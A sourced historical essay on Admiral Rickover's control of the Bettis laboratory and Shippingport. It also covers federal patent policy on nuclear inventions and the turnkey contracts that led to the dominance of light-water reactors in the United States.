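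In June 1951 Rickover arranged for three government engineers and three from Bettis to meet in an isolated room. He called this a "Quaker meeting" because they could sit in silence until they were ready to talk frankly. They needed ten days to overcome their distrust. Rickover then asked the group to settle a dispute about the control rods.

Argonne had designed gears inside the pressure vessel that moved the rods in two sets, so only two drive shafts had to pass through the vessel wall. The group concluded that these gears would never be reliable and that nobody could repair them once the reactor had run. Each rod would need its own drive with a motor outside the vessel, even though Bettis still had to find a way to seal the shafts.

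A similar meeting at Knolls, early in 1952, failed after a few sessions. Rickover expected to take part in engineering decisions, but Ralph Cordiner, the president of General Electric, thought the company should treat him like its other customers. In 1954 Rickover summed up the company's attitude as "Give us money, do not bother us, and we will do the job."

By 1955 the system at Bettis worked much faster. The Navy's requirement for a new submarine reactor reached the laboratory on 20 September. By about the end of November, Rickover's office and Bettis had settled the size of the core and the pressure vessel, the number of control rods and the method of refueling.

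Washington's control kept Bettis from pursuing research that did not help the Navy. But the contractor's engineers still did the calculations, drawings and tests, so reactor expertise was not confined to the government. They also had to defend their choices to well-informed critics, which was probably good preparation for designing a commercial reactor.

### Field offices and the ban on social contact

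The Commission opened an office in Pittsburgh immediately after signing the Westinghouse contract of December 1948. Geiger ran it from the Bettis site. He handled contracts and purchasing, while the laboratory and Washington dealt with each other directly on technical questions. His office initially reported to the Commission's larger Chicago office. In March 1958 Rickover had the Pittsburgh and Schenectady offices reorganized so that they dealt only with naval reactors and reported directly to him.

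Duncan describes the system as it worked around 1980, when there were seventeen field offices. Pittsburgh was the largest, with 61 civilians and seven officers, and Schenectady had almost as many. Each office head had to telephone Rickover on fixed days, even with nothing to report. The head also wrote him a weekly letter and attached reports from the office's assistants. The head saw an assistant's report only after the assistant had signed it, and could not reword it. He could add comments or cross out a minor paragraph, but Rickover had to be able to read the crossed-out text.

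These rules made it hard for a local manager to hide bad news. Like Rickover's engineers in Washington, the representatives could point out faults but were not supposed to give the contractor orders.

Rickover also worried that his representatives would come to see problems as the contractor saw them. Shipyard managers, for example, could always offer a reasonable explanation for a delay. He therefore barred the field staff and their families from social relationships with the contractors. Duncan states this rule in one sentence and quotes no written order. He does not explain how Rickover learned of violations, though colleagues in a small community would probably have noticed them.

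The ban protected the independence of the government's inspectors but did not separate the laboratory from its parent company. A Bettis engineer could still have dinner with a Westinghouse salesman. The field offices monitored tests, radiation safety, quality and spending on naval work, but not what engineers did after they moved to the commercial businesses.

Rickover also limited movement from the contractors into his own office. He preferred to hire young people and train them himself. Duncan mentions one exception, a physicist who had held responsible positions with a contractor. The physicist was probably Harry Raab, who started at Bettis as a Westinghouse employee in 1951 and moved to Washington in 1972.

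### Classification

The government classified much of the naval propulsion program, which legally limited its commercial use. Westinghouse could not simply offer a submarine reactor to a utility. In the preface to their 1974 book, Hewlett and Duncan write that classification still prevented them from describing the technology in full engineering detail. The preface does not include the rules that separated secret data from open data.

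The Commission relaxed secrecy when it needed help from industry. In 1955 it declassified most information about producing zirconium, which made it easier to attract new suppliers. Rickover's office also sponsored open handbooks on shielding, corrosion, reactor physics and the metals used in cores. Shippingport's builders published reports on its design and operation, and in February 1959 the Commission opened a reactor operators' school there that admitted foreigners.

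Rickover did not let the Commission's other reactor engineers visit the laboratories or the prototypes freely, because he thought visits would interrupt development and training. McCone felt certain after his 1958 tour that Naval Reactors' knowledge was not reaching the rest of the Commission's reactor staff.

These barriers held back outsiders more than they did Westinghouse. Engineers who moved from Bettis to the commercial group could not take classified drawings, but they knew which approaches had failed.

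### The representative in Shippingport's control room

In December 1957 Rickover stopped the start-up of Shippingport until Duquesne Light accepted a government representative who could shut the reactor down. Duncan describes the dispute in detail.

Duquesne's contract made the company responsible for the whole station on "completion of construction", defined as the moment when there was enough steam to bring the turbine up to speed and synchronize the generator with the grid. On 20 September Geiger wrote to Fleger that this was too early, because nobody would yet have tested the reactor's stability at different power levels. Fleger resented the suggestion that his company could not operate the plant safely. The Commission had been training his staff for three years, and he saw no reason to depart from the contract.

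Three weeks later an accident at the Windscale reactor in Britain released radioactivity into the air. British investigators blamed it partly on operators' errors of judgment, and Rickover cited the accident to support his case. He proposed to hand the station over on time but put government representatives at all the key positions, and suggested that Bettis employees could fill them. These Westinghouse employees would then have exercised the government's authority over one of the company's oldest customers.

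Fleger replied on 4 November that Duquesne would decide who could be present. His plan did not mention the Commission's authority, although the Commission owned the reactor. On 9 December he and Rickover reached a compromise. Duquesne would operate the plant with Westinghouse advisers whom the Commission had to approve, and would shut the reactor down if either Duquesne or the Commission raised a safety question.

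On 16 December Duquesne's operators were bringing the turbine up to speed when work stopped because Rickover's staff had found incomplete procedures and faults in the plant. People from all three organizations worked through most of the night to correct them. Rickover flew in the next day and decided that the agreement was also too weak. When the turbine was ready again that night, he called a halt. He wanted a government representative in the control room at all times, with authority to shut down the reactor himself.

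Duquesne's staff accepted that the Commission had legal duties as the owner, but they feared that its representative would use his power without proper regard for the company's electrical network. The parties broke the deadlock by choosing Lieutenant Commander Donald Iselin, a project manager they all trusted, and the start-up went ahead the next day.

The wording of the contract favored Fleger, but Rickover could delay the start-up. The two men soon agreed to keep a representative in the control room for as long as the contract lasted, which turned out to be about 25 years.

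The later rules for representatives at Shippingport were strict. Most representatives were current or former enlisted sailors who had trained for a year on reactors and served on a nuclear ship. They had to pass an eight-hour written examination at the plant and an oral one in Washington. On duty they could not leave the control room except in an emergency, do other work, or use first names with the operators. Rickover banned social contact with the staff of Duquesne and the contractors, and he had the shifts arranged so that no representative always worked with the same operators. These representatives had written instructions, mounted on a tripod where they could always see them.

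The representatives shut the reactor down only twice. On 15 March 1958 one of them stopped it because he thought Duquesne was cooling it too quickly. On 10 June another stopped it until the company corrected problems with its nuclear instruments.

Rickover saw this record as proof that constant supervision did not greatly burden a well-run station. But the shutdowns do not measure the full effect of supervision, because operators may have been more careful when someone was watching. Some of Rickover's engineers thought he gave the representatives too much credit and the station's design and construction too little.

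The representative supervised how a commercial partner ran a government reactor. He did nothing to separate Bettis from Westinghouse, which could still use its experience at Shippingport when selling reactors to other utilities.

### The price of tight control

Critics complained that Rickover's methods left too little room for other companies. This was one of the objections to giving him Shippingport in 1953, and it came up again in 1962 when he proposed a much larger power reactor. Duncan writes that industry expected its role in the project to be too small, while supporters of public power expected industry's role to be too large. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the Navy's senior officer, and others similarly wondered whether a single technical group should decide which reactors the Navy developed. Rickover's hostility to outside proposals made it easy to suspect that he wanted a monopoly, even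 when his technical objections were sound.

The complaint was fairer for designers than for manufacturers. Between 1955 and 1966 the Commission spent about $421 million on making cores designed by Bettis, and roughly 70 percent of it went to contracts outside the laboratory. By the early 1960s, competition among zirconium suppliers had brought some prices below $4 a pound. Companies that wanted to design a naval reactor had far fewer opportunities, although Combustion Engineering got one small submarine project. In 1955 Rickover kept a troubled submarine project at Knolls rather than move it to Bettis, partly because he wanted Westinghouse to have a competitor in water-cooled reactors.

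Rickover's supporters could reply that his methods produced working reactors. The first core of the *Nautilus* cost $4 million and lasted 62,000 miles, while the third cost about $3 million and lasted 140,000. At the time of the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, he was responsible for 152 reactors, and none had ever had an accident nearly as serious.

The contrast between the two laboratories also seems to support Rickover. Bettis accepted his control and had its first reactor running about two years before Knolls, whose sodium-cooled plant then developed leaks. But sodium was harder to work with than water, and Knolls had other duties. Hewlett and Duncan add that the long conflict with General Electric probably used up energy that both sides could have spent on the reactor. Rickover's attempts to impose control, as well as the company's resistance, may therefore have caused some of the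 delay at Knolls.

By 1967 Westinghouse could build a large civilian reactor without Rickover's office directing the design. In August 1962 the Commission had invited companies to help build a large power station of a proven type. Duncan thinks opponents within the agency probably kept this project away from Rickover. The project led to Connecticut Yankee, a 580-megawatt station with a Westinghouse pressurized-water reactor, which began producing electricity in August 1967.

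## Who owned the inventions and who could learn from them

The government owned the inventions that Westinghouse's engineers made at Bettis, and the Commission opened the design of Shippingport to anyone who wanted to study it. Westinghouse therefore could not use patents from the laboratory to keep competitors out of the reactor business. But its own people had done the work, which still gave it an advantage. Rickover made a similar point to Congress when he argued that contractors did not need patents.

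### Patents under the 1946 and 1954 Acts

At the time, a United States patent let its owner stop others from using an invention for 17 years. The owner could also license others to use it, usually for a royalty.

Under the 1946 Act, nobody could patent an invention that was useful only for producing fissionable material or using it in a weapon. The Commission could declare other nuclear patents affected with the public interest and let companies use them for a reasonable royalty. Who owned a contractor's inventions depended on its contract. Senator John Pastore of the Joint Committee recalled in 1961 that before 1954 everything was secret, and that all inventions made under the Commission's contracts became government property.

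Section 152 of the 1954 Act made government ownership the general rule. Its present wording, in the U.S. Code's *Inventions conceived during Commission contracts; ownership; waiver; hearings*, covers any invention useful in atomic energy made or conceived under a Commission contract or subcontract, even if the Commission spent no money on the contract. A supplier that devised a new reactor valve under a subcontract from Bettis would lose title to it, just as Westinghouse would. The section also covered work outside the naval program. The Commission paid Westinghouse to develop its cluster control rod for commercial reactors, so the government would normally have owned inventions from that project too.

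The Commission could waive its claim and let the contractor own the patent. Rickover told Congress that under the Act "we could not, if we wished," give such patents away, which was true of his own office but not of the Commission.

He also testified in 1960 that only three contractors had objected to the Commission's patent terms, and that they did so because their contracts claimed more than the work required. Congress narrowed the law in a similar way in 1961. According to notes in the U.S. Code, Congress removed a claim to inventions arising from other relationships with the Commission and required waivers to be consistent with the policy of section 152.

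Companies could still patent what they developed with their own money, except for weapons. According to Rickover, private industry filed more than half of the patent applications in atomic energy in 1959. Section 153 limited these patents through compulsory licensing. After a hearing, the Commission could declare a patent affected with the public interest if the invention was of primary importance to atomic energy and others needed access to it. A qualified company could then license the invention for a reasonable royalty, even if the owner objected.

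Eisenhower had asked for such a provision in February 1954. He worried that the few companies already working for the Commission could build a patent monopoly before others had a chance to enter the field. He hoped five years would be enough, and the section at first covered only patents whose owners applied before September 1959. Congress later extended the deadline several times.

### Rickover's testimony

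On 2 June 1961 Rickover appeared before a Senate subcommittee considering a single patent policy for the whole government. The hearing record, *National Patent Policy* (U.S. Senate, 1961), also includes an interview he gave to Senator Russell Long in April 1960.

Federal agencies followed opposite patent rules at the time. The Commission and the new space agency, NASA, took title to inventions made under their contracts. The Defense Department, which spent almost 70 percent of the government's research and development money, let its contractors keep title and usually took only a free license for its own use. Rickover, who managed contracts for both the Commission and the Navy, said he had been able to use the Commission's patent terms in both.

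Rickover argued that the public should own what it had paid for. The Defense Department's rule, he said, had made sense when a company slightly modified a product it had already developed. Reactors were different, because the government had supplied about 92 percent of the research and development money in atomic energy, owned nearly all the facilities and carried the risk. He added that companies applied the same principle to their own engineers, who usually had to sign over any inventions as a condition of employment because the company was paying for the work.

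Rickover also thought that private title slowed the spread of information, because a contractor that hoped for a valuable patent had a reason to keep quiet until it could apply. His main example was Ramo-Wooldridge, an engineering company that managed missile work for the Air Force and kept the commercial rights to its inventions. He said that its subcontractors withheld helpful information because they feared the company would take advantage of them. But he admitted that some of the Commission's contractors were also slow to issue reports, so public title did not guarantee prompt disclosure.

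He answered the fear that companies would refuse government work by saying that they wanted know-how more than patents. A contract improved a company's competitive position by giving it skills, ideas and trained staff at public expense. Someone given the blueprints of a generator, he said, "still couldn't make it properly" without going into the factory to see how it was done.

This argument implied that government ownership of patents would not harm contractors, but also that it would do little to help their competitors. Rickover reported that only 10 or 11 of the Commission's contractors produced 90 percent of the patents for peaceful uses of atomic energy, so although anyone could use the inventions, most of the people making them worked for a few companies.

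Senator Clinton Anderson, a long-serving member of the Joint Committee, cited the Yankee station as proof that the policy worked. He did not believe that the government had charged Yankee's builders anything for patent rights, and Rickover confirmed this. Anderson exaggerated when he added that Yankee followed Shippingport's design exactly, since the two plants had quite different cores and containment. Because the government held title, any other vendor could have used the same patents on the same terms, but Yankee's owners still chose the company that had designed Shippingport.

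### The companies' answer

Rickover was the only witness that day, so the companies' case came mostly from senators. John McClellan, the subcommittee's chairman, summarized two objections to government title, that inventions would not reach the market and that contractors would lose interest in government research.

The first objection is based on the cost of turning an invention into a product. A company may have to build a factory, test the product and find customers before it earns anything. If competitors can copy the product as soon as it sells, the company has taken the risk for their benefit. An exclusive right gives it time to recover the investment.

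Senator Philip Hart said small companies had made this case well in earlier testimony, because they needed protection to finance marketing a new product. Senator Clair Engle described a research firm of about 65 people with a government contract worth about $85,000. The firm complained that the government had claimed an idea that came mostly from the firm's other work, and that a big company had ended up making the product. Rickover blamed the contracting officer. He agreed that a company should keep rights in proportion to what it had already developed itself, and he was willing to consider exceptions for small businesses.

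Rickover did not accept the general argument that products stay off the market without an exclusive patent. Long had challenged many witnesses, including representatives of the National Association of Manufacturers, to name such a product, and he said none had done so. Rickover knew of no case in atomic energy. He thought that perhaps one government invention in 500 might go unused for lack of an exclusive patent, but that the ordinary risk of a new product could also be to blame.

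Critics of private title also feared that it would strengthen companies that were already large. According to a statement to the U.S. Senate (1961) in defense of private title, this was the main argument of Lee Loevinger, an assistant attorney general, who repeated the attorney general's 1947 recommendation for government ownership.

The evidence on whether contractors would refuse work over patent terms is more mixed than Rickover suggested. No company had ever turned him down over patents, but he also mentioned that drug companies had rejected government money for cancer research until they received patent rights, and that General Electric had been unwilling to develop a gyroscope for NASA. Military agencies had offered General Electric the same contract on better patent terms. A company that wanted government money to develop reactors could not turn to another agency for better terms,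 because the Commission controlled the field, so Rickover's success in finding contractors does not prove that other agencies could have found them as easily.

The argument about reaching the market was also fairly weak for reactors. Utilities ordered power stations before vendors built them, so a vendor did not have to build a large stock of reactors and hope to sell them. Very few companies could copy a reactor quickly, even if the law allowed it.

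### Waivers and the Bayh-Dole exception

By the late 1970s, after the Department of Energy had taken over the former Commission's laboratories, Rickover thought waivers were undermining the law. In *Government Patent Policy*, he complained that the department's regulations invited contractors to request waivers and encouraged officials to approve them. He reported a dramatic increase in requests but gave no figures.

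He had little faith in "march-in" rights, which let the government license a contractor's patented invention to others. Using them would require officials to track each patent throughout its life. According to a federal report he cited, the government had never used these rights as of December 1975, although since 1963 presidential policy had required agencies to keep them.

Congress then moved toward private ownership of inventions. In his 1979 statement on the *University and Small Business Patent Procedures Act*, Rickover summarized a bill that would let universities and small businesses keep their inventions in almost all cases. A version became law in 1980 and is usually called the Bayh-Dole Act. According to GAO, Congress's audit agency, President Reagan extended the policy to large contractors in 1983, but only as far as existing law permitted.

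The Bayh-Dole Act lets the government make an exception at the naval laboratories to a contractor's usual right to keep title to its inventions. Under section 202 of title 35 of the U.S. Code, the exception is available for government-owned, contractor-operated laboratories of the Department of Energy that work mainly on "naval nuclear propulsion" or weapons. The department may write into the contract that the government will own inventions from those programs.

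It would matter most if a university or another nonprofit ran Bettis or Knolls. The Act does not give large companies a right to keep title, and section 152 still applies to their nuclear inventions. A subsidiary of Fluor, a large company, runs both laboratories today, so it needs a waiver to own a nuclear invention made there. On this point, the current rule for naval reactor work is close to the one Rickover defended in 1961.

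### The opening of Shippingport

Patents cover only part of what a company needs to know to build a reactor. Shippingport, unlike the submarine plants, had no military use, so the Commission could share much more about it. Hewlett and Duncan write that the Commission could declassify every aspect of the station's design and operation.

In 1954 and 1955, Bettis, Duquesne Light and Rickover's group held four technical seminars for hundreds of engineers from private industry and the Commission's installations. Westinghouse then released thousands of technical reports on the project. Hewlett and Duncan suggest that engineers had perhaps never documented a project so thoroughly.

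Competitors at the seminars saw the design well before the station ran, but Bettis had not yet settled all of it. An engineer who attended in 1954, for example, could not have learned what fuel the blanket would use, because Rickover did not choose uranium dioxide until April 1955.

Later reports covered problems as well as successes. At a 1961 conference in Tokyo, Fleger of Duquesne, Harry Mandil of Rickover's office and Philip Ross, the general manager of Bettis, described the station's first four years. According to Duncan's summary, the station had made two runs of 1,000 hours at full power with its first seed and three of 1,300 hours with its second. Three coolant pumps had failed, all in the same circuit but not all of the same design, and some of the steam generators had needed modification. Another vendor could use this information to decide which equipment to test most carefully.

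Duquesne also taught courses in reactor safety and operation. According to Hewlett and Duncan, more than a hundred trainees from eleven countries, including the United States, took them over six years. They gained practical experience they could not get from a report. But learning to run a reactor was more useful to utilities than to companies that wanted to design one.

This openness also helped Westinghouse. Utilities were more likely to buy a pressurized-water reactor if their engineers understood it and had seen one working. Foreign visitors could become customers, or work for manufacturers that later bought a license.

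### What a competitor could learn about the fuel

Shippingport's blanket fuel shows how published information could be useful but limited. Its basic design, uranium dioxide pellets in zirconium-alloy tubes, is easy to describe.

A competitor could learn a great deal from the reports, starting with the fact that oxide fuel worked. Bettis had worked largely on metal alloys that contained up to 12 percent molybdenum and niobium, or up to 3.8 percent silicon. It built loops in a research reactor to expose samples to hot water and radiation together. None of the alloys went into Shippingport's blanket, but other companies could learn from the results which materials to avoid. Reports could also include the dimensions of the fuel, the composition of the tubes and the conditions in the core. By 1961 a competitor also knew that the blanket had lasted well beyond its design life.

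A report could specify the size of a fuel pellet and the gas to use around a weld, but a new factory would still need practice to produce good welds every day and inspectors who could recognize a bad one. Shippingport's core contained almost 100,000 fuel elements, so even if only one in a thousand had leaked, there would have been about 100 leaks. The pellets had to be free of serious cracks and fit closely inside the tubes. Hot zirconium reacts with air, so welders had to protect the metal while they sealed the ends.

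The Bettis engineers also knew how much to trust the published results. They had run the tests, discussed doubtful samples and argued for one fuel or the other before Rickover made his choice. If a customer wanted a larger core or hotter water, they could judge which results still applied and which tests to repeat. An engineer who had only read the reports would probably have had to repeat more of the tests or leave a larger margin for error.

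A competitor could close this gap, but it needed money, time and people with related experience. General Electric, which chose the same fuel materials for Dresden, had a large nuclear staff and its own test reactor at Vallecitos. A company without such resources would have learned much less from the same information.

Westinghouse did not have all the know-how from Shippingport either. Hewlett and Duncan point out that enlarging the submarine equipment took much more than putting new dimensions on old blueprints. Bettis left many of the problems this raised to the manufacturers so that its own designers could concentrate on the core. The companies that made the pressure vessel and steam generators therefore gained skills too, although Westinghouse had the advantage of knowing which suppliers were reliable.

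Two of these manufacturers, Combustion Engineering and Babcock & Wilcox, later sold pressurized-water reactors. Both were established boiler makers, so they already had factories and utility customers when they entered the nuclear business. Their contract work on naval reactors and Shippingport had also given them practical experience that no published report could provide.

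## Orders, losses and the dominance of light water

Westinghouse and General Electric used their early start to win most of the American reactor market, but lost about $1 billion on the contracts that opened it. Around 2010, the United States had 104 working power reactors. Westinghouse had designed 48 of them, General Electric 35, Combustion Engineering 14 and Babcock & Wilcox seven. All four companies had worked on naval reactors.

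### Oyster Creek and the turnkey contracts

By 1962 utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors. The small demonstration plants worked, but their electricity cost too much. Vendors expected larger plants to cost less per kilowatt of capacity, but utilities would not risk buying one, and the Commission showed no interest in subsidizing them. *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power* (Montgomery and Quirk, 1978) describes how the Joint Committee broke the deadlock by setting aside $20 million of the Commission's money for large light-water plants.

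Westinghouse won the next two orders, Connecticut Yankee and San Onofre, and built both plants under turnkey contracts. In a turnkey contract, the vendor designs and builds the whole station, gets it licensed and tests it before handing it to the utility. The fixed price covered everything except interest during construction. After the subsidy, the two plants cost their owners around $180 per kilowatt, still more than the $110 to $160 for coal plants.

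In December 1963 General Electric agreed to build the Oyster Creek station for Jersey Central Power and Light at $132 per kilowatt, without a subsidy. Nuclear fuel was already cheaper than coal, and at this price the whole station was cheaper too. Oyster Creek became the first American reactor that a utility ordered for economic reasons alone.

Westinghouse soon offered similar prices. Smaller manufacturers such as General Atomics and Allis-Chalmers also offered turnkey contracts, but General Electric and Westinghouse won the orders. Montgomery and Quirk count 13 turnkey plants, while the U.S. Department of Energy study counts 14 because it includes a contract with a capped price. In June 1966 General Electric announced that it would no longer sell complete plants at a fixed price in the United States. Westinghouse stopped at about the same time but did not say so formally until 1971.

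### The estimated losses

Montgomery and Quirk estimated the losses by comparing what utilities reported paying with what the plants should have cost to build, according to a 1974 cost model that an engineering firm had prepared for the Commission.

| Vendor and plants | Estimated loss ($ million) | Estimated cost ($ million) | Price to utilities ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **General Electric** | **608** | **1,381** | **773** |
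| Quad Cities 1 and 2 | 198 | 448 | 250 |
| Dresden 2 and 3 | 183 | 413 | 230 |
| Millstone | 85 | 182 | 97 |
| Oyster Creek | 79 | 170 | 91 |
| Monticello | 63 | 168 | 105 |
| **Westinghouse** | **471** | **949** | **478** |
| Point Beach 1 and 2 | 201 | 329 | 128 |
| Robinson | 101 | 179 | 78 |
| Ginna | 78 | 161 | 83 |
| Connecticut Yankee | 57 | 149 | 92 |
| San Onofre | 34 | 131 | 97 |

On these figures, the companies recovered only 54 percent of their costs. Montgomery and Quirk call the estimates "at best, educated guesses", because the firm's earlier cost estimates had not been very accurate. But the total of $1,079 million is close to the combined losses of about $1 billion that William Mooz, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, reported from what executives of the two companies told him.

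Even allowing for inflation, the two companies probably spent more of their own money winning the civilian market than the government had spent on the first nuclear submarine, the *Nautilus*, which cost about $200 million. Naval work had given Westinghouse a reactor to sell, but selling it this way required a very large company. The Department of Energy study concludes that other manufacturers could not have matched the prices and survived the losses.

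### Why the prices were too low

According to the usual account, Oyster Creek was a loss leader, a product sold below cost to attract customers. General Electric's engineers expected to lose money on the first plant. They hoped experience would reduce costs enough for the company to break even if it built two more.

Montgomery and Quirk doubt that this explains the size of the losses. Westinghouse gave Mooz four reasons for its overruns:

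- Labor costs rose by 30 percent a year from 1967, compared with about 5 percent before.
- Workers became less productive.
- Licensing became more expensive.
- The environmental movement began to oppose plants.

All of these problems became serious only after 1966, when the companies had already withdrawn their fixed prices. Montgomery and Quirk found no sign that the vendors had foreseen them before the utilities did.

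*The Turnkey Era in Nuclear Power* (Burness, Montgomery and Quirk, 1980) treats the fixed-price turnkey contracts as a case study in how regulated companies share risk. It suggests that the contracts were a temporary way to divide two kinds of risk. Nobody knew whether large reactors would work, and the vendors had the most to gain from proving that they did, so they took the technical risk. Once the technology seemed sound, the remaining risk was cost. Utilities could bear this more easily because they were regulated monopolies and could usually pass higher costs on to customers. A vendor that kept offering fixed prices would have had to add a large premium for unexpected costs. It would also have had a reason to save on construction even if this made the plant more expensive to run.

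Deliberately low prices and inflation could both have contributed to the losses. General Electric said in its annual report in 1967 that commitments it had made to win acceptance for the new technology were still affecting its earnings, which suggests that it had set some prices low on purpose. It had done much the same at Dresden in 1955. But it had hoped to break even on its third plant, so it did not plan to lose almost half of what it spent on seven reactors. Inflation after 1966 probably accounts for much of the difference between the planned and actual losses.

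### The rush of orders and the overruns

The largest wave of early orders came as the fixed prices ended. Montgomery and Quirk give these yearly totals for the United States:

| Year | Orders | Cancellations |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 7 | 0 |
| 1966 | 21 | 0 |
| 1967 | 31 | 0 |
| 1968 | 16 | 0 |
| 1969 | 8 | 0 |
| 1970 | 15 | 1 |
| 1971 | 21 | 1 |
| 1972 | 38 | 5 |
| 1973 | 37 | 5 |
| 1974 | 33 | 11 |
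| 1975 | 4 | 6 |
| 1976 | 3 | 10 |

In the year and a half after the turnkey offers ended, utilities ordered 44 plants under contracts that left them to pay any overrun. They had almost no other prices to go by, so they used the turnkey prices to judge what a reactor cost. Official forecasts encouraged them. Alvin Weinberg, the physicist who had suggested pressurized water in 1946, predicted that reactors ordered in 1966 would make electricity 25 percent more cheaply than coal. The Commission's first published estimate, commissioned in March 1968, was about $135 per kilowatt for a large plant and assumed no inflation. Its next estimate, in June 1969, was $250.

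Utilities also bought reactors to reduce their dependence on coal and oil, and because many people then regarded nuclear power as clean. Regulators let utilities earn a return on the money they invested, so an expensive plant with cheap fuel could increase their profits. AIER (2026), a paper from a free-market research institute, calls this system a de facto insurance policy for utilities that bought an experimental technology.

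Nuclear plants took so long to build that many utilities had ordered them before mistakes became obvious. By the time Oyster Creek began commercial operation in late 1969, about 45 utilities had ordered or built nuclear plants. The table below shows how the average cost estimate for plants under construction changed, in dollars per kilowatt.

| Year of order | First estimate | January 1973 | April 1976 |
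|---|---|---|---|
| 1966, turnkey | 126 | 157 | – |
| 1966, other contracts | 122 | 277 | 429 |
| 1967 | 148 | 319 | 539 |
| 1968 | 156 | 359 | 578 |

The figures exaggerate the increase somewhat. Plants dropped out of the average when they were finished, so the later columns give more weight to the slowest projects. General inflation also accounts for part of the rise, since prices across the economy went up 67 percent between 1968 and 1976. Even so, reactor costs rose much faster than other prices. Utilities with turnkey contracts paid little of the increase, and the others paid nearly all of it.

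Montgomery and Quirk attribute most of the early overruns to bottlenecks. A 1970 survey found that labor trouble had delayed 28 plants, licensing 25 and late pressure vessels 21. The Commission's staff also could not keep up with applications, and the wait for a construction permit grew from about a year for utilities that applied in 1966 to more than three years for those that applied in 1970. Montgomery and Quirk argue that new environmental and safety requirements, many of them resulting from challenges by outside groups, became the main cause after 1970.

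The expected savings from experience did not appear either. Plants finished after 1985 cost on average more than three times as much as earlier ones, after adjusting for inflation. The Department of Energy study calls this a "reverse learning curve." Larger reactors were more complicated, safety rules changed during construction, and about half of the utilities that bought a reactor bought only one, so they never applied what they had learned to a second. The study says the data are not enough to determine how much each cause contributed.

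### Combustion Engineering and Babcock & Wilcox

Combustion Engineering and Babcock & Wilcox, the two rivals that took market share from Westinghouse, had supplied parts for Shippingport and worked on naval reactors. Both began to win orders just after the turnkey period. According to the Department of Energy study, the plants they sold then were based on the original Westinghouse design. Combustion Engineering later developed its own version, System 80, and sold three to the Palo Verde station in Arizona.

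These companies avoided the turnkey losses by entering the market late. They also gave Westinghouse competition that General Electric did not face, because no other company sold boiling-water reactors in quantity in the United States.

Every successful vendor had therefore held naval contracts, but these did not guarantee success. Foster Wheeler had also made steam generators for Shippingport, but no utility bought the power reactor it offered. In all, ten other American companies built experimental or demonstration reactors or proposed designs without establishing a lasting business. The four that succeeded had also sold boilers, turbines or other heavy equipment to utilities for decades, so the effect of their naval experience is hard to separate from that of their other advantages.

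The Department of Energy study found that plants from all four vendors cost about the same per unit of capacity, and it could not detect any advantage for either pressurized or boiling water reactors. Westinghouse's early start seems to have helped it win customers more than it lowered its construction costs.

In 1953 Chet Holifield warned Congress that a few large companies might monopolize nuclear power. The question was still open in 1968, when the consultants Arthur D. Little gave the Commission and the Justice Department a report on it, *Competition in nuclear power supply industry*. By then Westinghouse and General Electric dominated the market.

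### The lock-in argument

Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, argued that light water had become locked in, even though other types of reactor may have been better. In his account, the US Navy adopted light water early and developed it heavily for submarines, so it was far ahead when a civilian market appeared and became entrenched before its rivals were ready.

The argument depends on increasing returns, meaning that a technology improves as more people use it. Suppose the first plant of type A costs $100 million and the first of type B costs $120 million, and each doubling of the number of plants cuts the cost by 10 percent for A and 15 percent for B. By the sixteenth plant, B would be cheaper, at about $63 million compared with $66 million. But the first utility to buy a plant chooses A, and by the fourth plant A costs $81 million, while B still costs $120 million. Each buyer sensibly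 chooses A, so B is never built, even though it would eventually have cost less.

An early lead can also grow in ways the price does not reflect, as suppliers build factories for one type of reactor, universities train engineers to run it, and regulators learn how to judge it. *The Political Economy of Nuclear Reactors and Safety* adds that accumulated know-how, American politics and the interests of American industry kept engineers from developing safer alternatives, even after severe accidents.

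The turnkey contracts fit Cowan's argument well. They led to dozens of light-water reactor orders within a few years, and the Commission responded by phasing out its demonstration programs. Irvin Bupp and Jean-Claude Derian had already argued in *Light Water* (1978) that vendors' optimistic prices and official endorsements reinforced each other, so that buyers mistook forecasts for experience. Light water's success was not obvious in the first years of civilian nuclear power, when gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*.

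The reverse learning curve complicates the argument, however, because falling construction costs cannot have kept light water ahead if American plants became more expensive as companies built more of them. Familiarity, existing suppliers and confidence would have to explain most of its lead.

Critics can also reply that the other types had their chance. The Department of Energy study argues that light water won because it performed better in the Commission's own experiments and demonstration plants:

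- **Organic-cooled:** The plant at Piqua, Ohio, started its chain reaction two years after workers had finished building it. The Commission ended its support for the type in 1963.
- **Sodium-cooled with graphite:** The Hallam plant in Nebraska suffered equipment failures, and the Commission gave up the design in 1964.
- **Heavy water:** Two projects ran into delays and operating problems.
- **Fast breeder:** The Fermi plant near Detroit began operating in 1963, and part of its core melted in 1966.

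This comparison was not entirely fair. By the time these plants started up, the government had been paying Bettis to solve light water's problems for more than a decade, and Hallam might have done better after a similar effort. But the Navy had also spent heavily on a sodium-cooled reactor at Knolls, and leaks in the one on the *Seawolf* led Rickover to replace it with a water-cooled plant.

Fuel supply gave light water another advantage. Light water reactors need enriched uranium, which the United States could produce in the huge plants it had built for its weapons program. Britain, France and Canada at first developed reactors that could use natural uranium, with graphite or heavy water as the moderator. Those designs lost much of their appeal once the United States offered its allies enriched fuel at an attractive price. This advantage also came from public spending, but the spending was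 for weapons and had little to do with submarines.

Experience abroad also counts against the idea that a clearly better reactor lost. Britain kept building gas-cooled reactors, many of them very late and over budget, and then chose a Westinghouse design for its Sizewell B station. Canada, however, built a successful business on heavy-water reactors, so light water was not the only workable type.

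The evidence for lock-in is strongest on timing. Naval work made light-water reactors available when utilities wanted to buy, and the fixed prices then led utilities to adopt them before anyone could compare them properly with the alternatives. No one has shown whether another reactor type would have been cheaper or safer with the same investment.

### How many reactors descend from the *Nautilus*?

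A speaker at a 2004 seminar on the submarine's history made the much broader claim that about 400 of the world's roughly 420 power reactors, or 95 percent, were descendants of the *Nautilus* and other naval reactors (Naval Submarine League, *The Influence of Nautilus and Naval Nuclear Power on Civilian Nuclear Power*, 2004).

The actual mix of reactors at the time does not support this. In round numbers, the world had about 440 power reactors in 2004:

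| Type | Approximate number | Connection with the *Nautilus* |
|---|---|---|
| Pressurized-water, Western designs | 215 | Direct, mostly through Westinghouse, its licensees and its former suppliers |
| Pressurized-water, Soviet designs | 50 | Separate development |
| Boiling-water | 90 | Partial, mainly fuel and materials |
| Heavy-water | 40 | Little or none |
| Gas-cooled | 25 | Little or none |
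| Soviet graphite-moderated | 17 | None |
| Fast breeder | 3 | None |

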